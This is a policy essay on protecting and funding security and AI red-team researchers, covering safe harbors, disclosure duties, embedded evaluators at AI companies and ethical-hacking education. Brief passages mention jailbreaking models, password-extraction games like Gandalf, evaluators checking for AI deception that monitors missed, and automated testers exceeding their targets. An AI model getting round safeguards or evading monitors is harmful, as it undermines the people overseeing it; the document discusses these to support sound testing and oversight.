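The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorization and contains no defense for good-faith research. Security companies have campaigned for years to add one. In early 2025 the government opposed an attempt in the House of Lords to do so, partly because it feared that criminals would exploit the defense. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defense for researchers who find and share flaws, as long as they meet certain safeguards.

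If Parliament added a defense that researchers had to prove in court, it would protect them less than the Belgian approach does, because police could still arrest them and seize their computers before trial.

### What a company can promise

Changing the law takes years, so Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers voluntarily through a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorized under the CFAA, makes no DMCA claim and waives any terms that would forbid the work. Under the technical safe harbor, it promises to try not to suspend such researchers, to give them a transparent appeal if it does, and to restore the accounts of those it wrongly penalized.

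In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting services, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, unlike Meta and Anthropic, whose policies at the time gave them that power.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the paper called the wording ambiguous. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several other companies indicated they would change nothing until the government forced them to.

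On January 20, 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Customers who adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over that work (HackerOne, 2026). The new safe harbor covers unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards, which HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research did not clearly include.

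HackerOne also doesn't let a company decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, or withdraw protection from work already done. Once a company turns on the AI safe harbor, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. The older safe harbor is on by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI one.

A company can waive only its own rights and authorize attacks only on its own systems. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, make illegal images legal, or waive the rights of a stranger whose data appears during a test. The water utility, for example, could let outsiders test its assistant's web form and pump requests, but the assistant's model belongs to an AI company. A tester who jailbreaks the model through the assistant might have the utility's permission and still violate the AI company's terms.

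Adopting the safe harbor doesn't widen a program's scope either. If the company hasn't listed its chatbot as a target for testing, a safe harbor badge on its HackerOne page doesn't give anyone permission to attack the chatbot.

HackerOne's launch announcement doesn't name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. It lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the Department of Defense as customers, but customers don't necessarily adopt the safe harbor. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted it by looking for the badge on the company's program page. The number of badges would be a better measure of success than the list of customers, and the number of researchers who kept their accounts because of the safe harbor would be better still.

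### Won't attackers claim good faith?

An attacker who gets caught could claim to be a researcher. The company's security staff may not be able to tell the difference from the prompts, because both an attacker and a researcher might ask a chatbot for instructions for a weapon.

Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor should depend on what people do rather than who they are. Someone who steals data, sells a jailbreak or keeps a flaw secret has broken its conditions, whatever they say afterwards. A thief therefore gains little from the safe harbor, because most ways of profiting from the theft forfeit its protection. The ban on extortion in the Justice Department's policy and the ban on extra profit in Portugal's law work the same way.

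This argument is convincing for lawsuits and prosecutions, which happen after the test, when logs can show what the tester took and whether they filed a report. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company that waits to see whether someone extracting weapon instructions will file a report may act too late. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because a successful test can itself produce dangerous material.

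For that reason, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own access keys to the model and would answer for any misuse of them. The company could then suspend unknown accounts quickly while leaving approved ones alone. But this favors people with connections, one of the problems the proposal was meant to solve. An independent appeals process would help other researchers, but only after they had lost access.

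Prior approval seems justified for the most dangerous subjects, despite that drawback. But nobody can build a weapon from the results of the researcher studying rental advice, so a company would risk little by letting her work without approval and judging her conduct later.

### Why infrastructure owners want to be asked first

A chatbot company can usually undo the effects of an unexpected test by closing an account, but a water utility may not be able to undo them, because even a harmless-looking scan can freeze an old controller. An uninvited tester can't arrange for someone to run the pumps by hand if that happens, and may not know that the address being scanned belongs to a pump.

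Nobody inside the utility can vouch for an uninvited tester, so operators may disconnect equipment or call the police. Careless testers can also leave openings behind. In 2024, CISA's red team used a web shell that earlier testers had forgotten to remove. Automated testers may go beyond their assigned targets, as several did in 2026.

The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider whether a case involves critical infrastructure or public safety, either of which makes a charge more likely. They should still decline to prosecute good-faith testing, but a tester who stopped a pump would have trouble showing that the work was designed to avoid harm. Belgium requires a written agreement before anyone tests a few sensitive bodies, such as its intelligence services.

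Owners can require consent for testing and still accept reports from outsiders. A utility could publish a disclosure policy that allows tests of its website and customer forms, forbids any contact with its control network, and offers a test rig to people who ask. It could also welcome reports from anyone who notices, without logging in, that a controller's screen is visible on the internet. The policy would not allow anyone to try the factory password, because a person who logs in has entered a system that runs real pumps.

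## Which policies get more systems tested?

Legal protection makes testing less risky, but it doesn't make an owner read a report, look for flaws or pay anyone to fix them. Governments have tried to get owners to do these things through legal duties and funding. Since autumn 2026, AI companies have also let selected outsiders work inside their offices.

| Policy | What it changes | Published results |
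|---|---|---|
| Duty to accept reports | Outsiders have somewhere to send a flaw | Counts of reports and fixes at US agencies |
| Duty to test | Owners have to look for flaws | Very little, because results go to regulators |
| Public sponsorship | Someone pays for tests that no company would run | Many counts of flaws, few of repairs |
| Access granted by companies | Outsiders see unreleased models and internal records | A first assessment in November 2026, heavily redacted |
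| Money for repair | Maintainers have time to fix what others find | Patches from one large contest, otherwise mostly spending |

### A duty to accept reports

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required US civilian agencies to accept reports of security flaws from the public. From September 2020, each agency had 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and two years to extend it to all its internet-accessible systems. In the policy, the agency must promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and it can't require them to give their names. It can ask them to wait a reasonable time before publishing a flaw, but it can't forbid publication permanently.

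When it issued the directive, CISA (2020) stressed that agencies also have to maintain a process for handling the reports. Many had no staff for this, so in July 2021 CISA opened a shared platform with a centrally managed intake system (CISA, 2024). A small agency can use it instead of building its own triage team.

CISA's vulnerability disclosure platform had received more than 1,300 valid reports by the end of 2022, and agencies had fixed more than 1,000 of the reported flaws, according to the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform Annual Report 2022* (2023). Few other policies have data on flaws fixed as well as flaws found. The figures don't show how many of these flaws the agencies would have found anyway, and they leave out agencies that handle reports themselves.

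The directive doesn't cover the private companies that run systems and hold data for the government. The Defense Department tried the idea with contractors that volunteered for a year-long pilot, which ended in April 2022. Hackers sent about 1,000 reports on 41 companies, and about 400 were valid, or nearly ten per company. Companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't.

The proposed Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act would require many contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. SecurityWeek reports that the bill instructs the White House budget office to require policies that follow NIST's guidelines, and the Defense Department to do the same for its own contractors. Several large technology and security companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

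The House passed the bill in March 2025. An earlier Senate version had cleared committee in November 2024 but then stalled, according to CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors*. Senators Mark Warner and James Lankford introduced a new version in May 2025. Policy Soup's tracking page, *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025* (2025), lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

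### A duty to test

A company can have an excellent disclosure policy and still receive no reports because nobody has looked for flaws in its systems. Some laws therefore require companies to arrange tests, as the EU's DORA regulation does for large banks.

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those that pose what it calls "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds.

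The act lets developers do all this with their own staff, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 asks them to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers who sign also promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who follow set conditions, or to retaliate by technical means such as closing their accounts. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

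The duty to test these models has applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The act's rules for high-risk uses of AI would matter more to the water utility, because an AI system that performs a safety function in water supply can count as high-risk. Its supplier would then have to test it and protect it against manipulation, for example through poisoned training data. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the EU requires adversarial testing of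 the model behind the utility's assistant, but not of the assistant itself.

Developers who follow the code send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries. Outsiders can't tell how many flaws the duty has uncovered or whether developers would have run the same tests without it.

### Public sponsorship

The White House backed the 2023 exercise at DEF CON because it wanted testing independent of the government and the developers. Governments can also pay for tests that no single company has much reason to run, such as Singapore's exercises in Asian languages.

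Such support can disappear with a change of government or priorities. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a hackathon in which the Defense and Energy Departments, CAISI and other agencies would invite "the best and brightest from U.S. academia" to look for flaws in AI systems. The plan set no date, budget or prize, and it is unclear whether the event took place. The proposed event was also narrower than the 2023 exercise, which anyone at the conference could join.

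Permanent institutes can keep testing models after a single event would have ended. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI employ specialists who test models before and after release, and they have contributed money, judges or analysis to Gray Swan's open contests. They can also handle findings too dangerous for a public event, such as instructions for a weapon. But they have largely relied on companies' consent for early access to models, so a company can limit what they see.

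Prizes let entrants choose their own methods. DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in its AI Cyber Challenge and required the finalists to release their systems as open source so that others could use them after the contest. The scoring rewarded teams for patching flaws as well as finding them, so DARPA could report how many of the planted flaws the systems had repaired. Organizers of most public exercises can report only how many problems people found.

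### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the risk depends heavily on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

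Earlier terms gave companies a lot of control over what outside testers could say. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and to keep results from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI offered to pay them regardless of the results.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

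A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four groups that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two groups' terms in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
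|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and every result on models that only OpenAI uses |
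| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

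A recent METR review shows why such rights matter. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. No outsider could have made that judgment without the private data, and under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, METR might have needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

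However, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

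OpenAI's program has drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce says the access it has is not comparable, and researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of the pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit any. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

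The pilots are also shorter than some researchers want. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce has only six weeks, although it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Selected evaluators or open testing?

Embedded evaluators can answer questions that entrants in an open contest can't. Entrants see only how a model responds, while METR's team at OpenAI is due to examine records from the company's largest run of trial-and-error training to look for misbehavior that OpenAI's monitors missed. Prompting the model from outside can't reveal that a monitor failed to record something.

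Open testing is better at finding failures that depend on unusual knowledge or large numbers of people. Six evaluators are unlikely to know Khmer, Oklahoma's history and the habits of water operators. Most entrants in Gray Swan's November contest broke nothing, and organizers could not have known in advance who would succeed. Outsiders can also repeat a test on a public model, but not on one that only OpenAI's staff may use. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, is among those who say repeatable tests matter as well as access.

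Selection also affects who can criticize. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval before the pilot, and OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could use them to avoid a persistent critic. Companies have much less control over who enters an open contest.

A regulator should not accept embedded evaluators as a replacement for public testing. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

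### Paying for repairs

Most public and prize money for testing goes to people who find flaws. This can leave users worse off when the people who fix those flaws are already overloaded. Suppose the volunteers behind an open-source program receive eight valid reports a week and can fix six. The backlog grows by about 100 flaws a year. If a sponsor offers larger bounties and reports rise to 12 a week, the backlog grows by about 300 a year. If the sponsor instead pays a part-time developer who fixes three more flaws a week, the backlog starts to shrink.

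The share of Internet Bug Bounty money that went to fixes was too small once AI made flaws easy to find. Other funders have paid for repairs more directly. In 2013 Google began rewarding people who made widely used open-source software more secure, not only those who reported bugs in it. Germany's government-funded Sovereign Tech Agency pays maintainers of such software. One of its programs has paid developers to work through old problems and offered bounties for both finding and fixing flaws.

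Public services need money for repairs too. The US infrastructure law of 2021 set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. A town could use a grant like this to replace an old controller.

Funders mostly report how much they spent and which projects they supported. They could learn more by comparing how long serious flaws go unfixed in funded projects and in similar ones that applied but received nothing. DARPA's contest provides better figures, but its systems mostly patched flaws that the organizers had planted. A patch that passes a contest's tests also still needs a maintainer to accept it.

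The case for funding repairs therefore rests mainly on the experience of overloaded projects such as curl. That experience is persuasive evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show which kind of funding works best. Sponsors of large searches could sensibly start by reserving part of the budget for the maintainers who handle the results.

### The objections

Small operators complain most about cost, and they have already stopped one US policy. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of public water systems. Three states sued, joined by two water industry groups, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its powers and imposed costs that small systems couldn't afford. A court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. One of the two groups, the National Rural Water Association, now helps run the volunteer project for small utilities.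 Its members seem to object less to outside help than to requirements that come without it.

Exempting the smallest organizations from a duty, as DORA does, would leave out water systems that are among the easiest to attack. It would be better to share the work. CISA's platform receives reports for many agencies, and a state could run a similar one for its water utilities, with staff who can tell a town which one or two flaws to fix first.

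Critics also fear that a duty will produce paperwork rather than real testing. A company can publish a disclosure policy and ignore the reports, or document an adversarial test that it designed to pass. Regulators can make this harder by asking for results, such as how long the company took to fix serious flaws and whether the fixes passed an independent retest. Evasion is easier to detect under the CISA directive, because a hacker whose report goes unanswered knows that the policy isn't working, whereas outsiders can't see a company's private tests of its own model.

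Owners worry that a detailed report will help attackers if it leaks. The worry is justified for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But secrecy can also hide a company's failure to act. One compromise is to give the complete report to someone with authority over the company. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government regulator would be more independent, but the report could leak from there too.

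The hardest objection to answer is that companies choose and often pay their own testers. Anthropic says that evaluators should have no stake in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture's main business includes helping organizations adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to publish findings that would discourage its customers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. It would prefer pooled or government funding.

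Refusing payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot, removes one source of pressure on the evaluator. But the evaluator still needs the company's permission to return, and may hesitate to publish findings that would stop the company from inviting it back. A pooled fund could address both problems if companies paid into it according to their size and an independent body assigned the evaluators. A company could object to a particular person for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but could not choose the replacement.

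## How are people taught to hack ethically?

Laws and funding can increase the demand for testing, but someone still has to train the testers. Besides technical skill, someone who tests the water utility's assistant needs to know how operators really use it, how to write a report that the staff can act on, and when to stop. A tester who plants a ticket that gets the assistant to issue a pump request hasn't helped anyone if they can't explain how to repeat it. Trying the same ticket on a real pump may burst a water main.

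### One contest task from start to finish

Many people start with a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, in which entrants attack systems that the organizers built with deliberate flaws. Each system hides a short piece of text, the flag, which entrants should be able to reach only by exploiting the flaw. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) traces these contests to DEF CON in the mid-1990s and describes two main formats. In a Jeopardy contest, entrants solve separate tasks for points. In an attack-defense contest, teams attack each other's network services while protecting their own.

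Suppose a beginner's task consists of a link to an imaginary water company's billing site, a login for a test customer, and the hint "Not every bill is yours." The beginner logs in and opens a bill. The web address ends in "bill=1042", so she changes the number to 1041, and another customer's bill appears. The site checks that she has logged in, but not that the bill belongs to her. She guesses that the company tested the site on its own account first, so she changes the number to 1. The flag is in that bill's address field. She pastes it into the scoring page and gets her points.

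She has learned to look for a common and serious flaw, and she could probably explain the fix, which is to check who owns a bill each time someone requests it. But the contest rewarded her only when she went on from bill 1041 to bill 1, a step that could get her into trouble on a real site. There, bill 1041 would have been all the proof she needed. Under a typical disclosure policy, she would have to stop at that point, delete her copy of the stranger's bill and report the flaw.

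### From the practice range to a real client

A practice range is a closed system that learners can attack at their own pace. Arizona State University's pwn.college works like a martial arts school, awarding real belts to students who complete its challenges, according to ASU News' *Hack like you 'meme' it* (2025).

University courses add theory and supervision. The University of Maryland's *When Is Hacking Ethical?* (2022) describes a one-credit course in which undergraduates break into websites to learn how to defend them. *Teaching DNS spoofing attack using a hands-on cybersecurity approach* describes a lab in which students practice redirecting people who type a correct web address to a fake site, using a virtual network with no real users. It reports that the lab improved students' performance but raised serious ethical issues.

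Cybersecurity clinics give students real clients, much as law and medical schools do. SDSU's *San Diego Cyber Clinic celebrates first anniversary* (2025) describes a clinic where students from three universities help small businesses, hospitals and schools. At one of the three, Cal State San Marcos, the work takes two semesters, according to slides from the CAE Community (2025), a network of US cybersecurity colleges. Students write a proposal and learn the tools in the first semester, then carry out the project and deliver a report to the client in the second.

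AI red-teaming has its own games, such as Gandalf, from the security company Lakera. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each level adds a stronger defense. Such games teach people to reword a request and notice what a filter misses. Winning on the fortieth try doesn't show how often the attack works, so a course should follow the game with repeated trials and a written report.

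| Form | What the learner practices | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Finding and exploiting a flaw against the clock | An owner to report to, and a reason to stop |
| Practice range | The same skills, in order of difficulty | The same |
| University course | Attack and defense, with the theory behind them | Real users and badly documented systems |
| Clinic | Agreeing on limits with a client and writing a report | Advanced attacks, since many clients need basic repairs first |
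| AI red-teaming game | Getting around a model's refusals | Success rates, and attacks through tools or documents |

### Do contests and clinics work?

The best-supported finding about contests is that students enjoy them. *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (Cole, 2022) compared contest exercises with traditional ones in an undergraduate introduction to computer security. Students followed step-by-step instructions in the traditional exercises but had to find their own way to a flag in the contest exercises. In surveys after the assignments, they reported significantly higher motivation for the contest exercises, but scores on the related exam questions did not differ significantly.

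Contests therefore seem to make students keener without teaching them more, at least as measured by exam questions. This is useful to teachers because keen students may practice by themselves. But the evidence comes from a single course, and an exam can't show whether students could still find a flaw a year later.

Evidence from schools is weaker. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of research on contests for schoolchildren, reports that students in one program solved more than 70 percent of the tasks on average, though this depends on how hard the tasks were. After one series of camps, more than 90 percent of students said they understood cybersecurity better, but their opinion is not a test of skill.

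Solving a capture-the-flag (CTF) task is an imperfect test of a student's skill. *Effectiveness of CTF education* (Barjas, Gilhespy and Björkqvist, 2022) compares it to an exam question that a student gets either right or wrong. A correct flag doesn't show whether the student understood the flaw, copied a published solution or asked an AI model.

Studies of careers have a similar problem. In 2022, the UK government ran a six-month online program for children aged 11 to 14. DCMS's *Cyber Explorers pilot evaluation final report* relies on surveys of the learners, including 5,107 children's answers about how likely they were to choose further cybersecurity qualifications. An 11-year-old's study plans are weak evidence of whether they will work in security ten years later. NCyTE (2025), a training center at a US community college, spent ten months studying what jobs graduates of recognized cybersecurity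 programs got and how well the jobs matched their training. This measures careers more directly, but it can't show how many graduates would have found the same work without the programs.

Clinics mostly measure their work by counting people and clients. The Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) reports that the clinics' consortium grew from five clinics to more than 60 in eight countries in five years, and has trained more than 3,700 students and helped more than 900 organizations. These totals don't show how many clients made the recommended repairs or how many students found jobs because of the clinic. The clinics know they need better measures, and they compared ways to measure their impact at a meeting described in the Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *ICDC at the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Research and Teaching Day* (2026).

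A clinic with more applicants than places could run a much stronger study by choosing students by lottery. A year later, researchers could ask both the applicants who got in and those who didn't to test the same unfamiliar system and write a report. Judges would grade the reports without knowing who had attended. The researchers could also compare the two groups' jobs at that point.

### Teachers, nurses and water operators

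People who don't write exploits can also learn to test AI systems. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published a guide for them, *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025). It describes events where the testers and subject experts need no extra IT skills. An event still needs a facilitator who understands AI models well, technical experts to run the platform, and about one helper for every 20 participants. The guide recommends a narrow question, prepared prompts and a practice run. After the event, the organizers send the findings to the model's owner and check, perhaps six months later, whether anything has changed.

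In the guide's main example, a teacher asks a chatbot to assess two math students, Chineme and David. Both hand in homework on time, score between B and A+, and never raise their hands. The chatbot writes that David has the potential to excel further and that Chineme could grow if she had opportunities to build confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues see a possible gender bias, because the chatbot makes David's success sound inevitable and Chineme's dependent on help.

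The teacher knows how much such a phrase matters in a school report, which an engineer might not. But Chineme is a Nigerian name, so the prompts differ in apparent origin as well as gender. A chatbot may also word its answer differently each time, so one pair of answers could differ by chance, and the guide warns against drawing conclusions from one biased answer. A better test, which would also require no programming, would use several girls' and boys' names from the same background and run each prompt 20 times. A colleague could then rate the answers with the names and pronouns removed.

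All four authors worked at Humane Intelligence, which runs such events. The guide advises organizations that can afford it to hire a partner, and gives Humane Intelligence as its example. A school could follow most of the steps without an outside partner.

At DEF CON in 2023, organizers recruited community college students partly because their backgrounds varied. A participant who wrote about the event for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that people outside the technology industry phrase their questions more like ordinary users. The participant got a model to reveal ten digits of a hidden credit card number. The participant also believes that people left with a better understanding of how chatbots work, though this is only one person's impression.

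Workers in other fields know about different dangers. Microsoft advises companies to include medical experts when they test a healthcare chatbot. A nurse knows that some patients describe a heart attack as indigestion, and can check whether the chatbot still tells them to get urgent help. A water operator could warn a hired tester that running a pump against a closed valve can wreck it, while stopping the pump may be harmless, so the tester knows which outcome to look for.

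Such people may be most useful over periods longer than a weekend event. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that harms in education, healthcare and employment can emerge gradually. A teacher who uses an AI tutor all year might notice that it gives some pupils easier problems each month, a pattern nobody could see in a 50-minute session.

### Does teaching attack create attackers?

Ramezanifarkhani (2023) argues in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students* that new students lack the knowledge and experience to understand the ethics, so an early course could embolden them to take risks. *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016) provides some evidence for this worry. It examined logs of students' malicious activity and a survey of students who had learned attack techniques, and found a potentially high risk of illegal or inappropriate behavior. It still recommends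 teaching attack alongside defense.

A newer survey asked more than 500 undergraduates about their interest in legal, ambiguous and illegal hacking. Manne (2026), in *To hack or not to hack, that is the ethical question*, reports that students interested in legal hacking also tended to be interested in the other two kinds. One of the researchers, Lawrence Sanders, warns of "ethical fading", in which hacking becomes so routine in authorized settings that people stop noticing where acceptable hacking ends. The survey can't show that this happens, because it measured interest and not behavior. General curiosity about hacking could explain the whole pattern.

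Sanders recommends screening tests to identify ethical hackers. But if people interested in legal hacking are usually interested in illegal hacking too, a test that rejected everyone drawn to illegal hacking would also reject many of the keenest future testers.

NSCR's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour* suggests the same overlap in a Dutch survey of 892 computing students aged 15 to 25. A narrow majority had recently committed an online offense, often a simple one such as guessing a password or copying files. Those who broke the law also used their skills to help others, for instance by reporting vulnerabilities. Many students have evidently committed an offense before anyone offers them a hacking course, so postponing the course may only delay the discussion of limits.

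UK police try to steer people away from illegal hacking with warning letters, home visits and workshops on the law and careers. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people whom police had referred to the program since December 2017. By September 2025, six (0.58 percent) had a proven later offense under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8 percent) had a proven offense of any kind.

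The agency compares the 0.58 percent with a survey in which 1.14 percent of teenagers reported persistent cyber offending. This comparison makes the program look better than it should, because people can admit to offenses that the police never prove. The 0.58 percent is also based on only six cases, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3 percent. The agency had no comparison group and does not claim that the program caused the low rate.

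In *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) examined whether the workshops work better than visits and letters. They invited 182 recipients of these interventions to take a survey, and 23 responded. Respondents reported less offending after police contact than before, but the 12 who had attended a workshop did not report significantly less than the others. A survey this small could easily miss a real difference. Officers also chose whom to invite to the workshops partly by how serious the person's offending seemed, which could make the workshops look less effective. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomized trial.

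*An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* describes Hack_Right, a Dutch program that places young first offenders in organizations that teach them ethical hacking. The Hague University of Applied Sciences reports that its evaluators interviewed 28 people about 14 pilots and found that the content varied between participants. The evaluators, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, conclude that the program needs a firmer basis in theory and more consistent delivery. Their interviews can help improve the program, but they cannot establish whether it reduces crime.

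### Practicing when to stop

Courses vary in how seriously they treat consent. A lecturer writing in Times Higher Education's *Should I be worried about where my cybersecurity students will end up* says that ethics is missing from the ethical hacking syllabus, apart from a legal caution that mainly protects the university. The workshop in *Gathering Insights from Teenagers' Hacking Experience with Authentic Cybersecurity Tools* (2019) taught its 28 participants, aged 13 to 15, about law, ethics and white-hat hacking after they had tried the tools.

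Students could also practice stopping at the limits of what they are authorized to attack. An instructor might give them written permission to attack three machines on a practice network that also contains a fourth, with an easy password and what looks like real customer data. Anyone who entered the fourth machine would lose marks, even if they had captured every flag on the other three.

In a second exercise, students could report a flaw to an instructor who plays a manufacturer and doesn't answer for a week. They would have to decide whether to write again, ask a coordinator for help or publish, and then defend their choice. Neither exercise guarantees good behavior after graduation, but unlike an essay on ethics, both let a teacher see how students act under temptation.

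### What replaces the first paid bug?

Beginners could once learn on practice sites and then earn a little money by reporting simple flaws, but AI tools now find many of those flaws first. Zorz reports that most of the experienced researchers in HackerOne's survey have turned to more complex bugs, and that 85 percent said they were building their AI skills. Beginners can't do the same, because finding complex bugs takes experience they used to get by finding simple ones.

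Contests are also becoming a less reliable way to prove ability. The University of Chicago (2026) reports that AI agents solved hacking challenges in demonstrations at DEF CON in 2025. *To Play or Not to Play* (2026), which draws on one team's 20 years of contests, predicts that new technology will make fair competitions harder to design. Organizers can supervise entrants and ban AI, or allow it and set tasks that require people to direct an agent and check its work, so employers should know which kind of contest an applicant won.

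Paid work checking bug reports and repairing flaws is the most promising replacement for a beginner's first bug bounty, and projects like curl are short of people to do it. An apprentice would take an AI-written report, try to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and test the proposed patch. The apprentice could start with old reports whose verdicts are already known, to avoid adding to maintainers' work, and move on to new ones after judging enough of the old ones correctly.

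Paying apprentices to check a scanner's claims would not cost much. Curl's team probably spent between 70 and 90 hours checking the 45 claims from Anthropic's scanner. At $25 an hour, an apprentice who took twice as long would earn $3,500 to $4,500, less than GitHub pays for one high-severity flaw. The pay would also be steadier than bounties.

AI may take over the easier checking too, so apprentices would need harder cases and a mentor to explain the ones they got wrong. Mentoring would take experts' time, and nobody has shown that such an apprenticeship would train testers as well as years of bug hunting did.

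Clinics could also give students a first job if grants paid their wages. With a utility's written permission, a student could check the repairs that DEF CON Franklin's volunteers make and explain the results to the operator.
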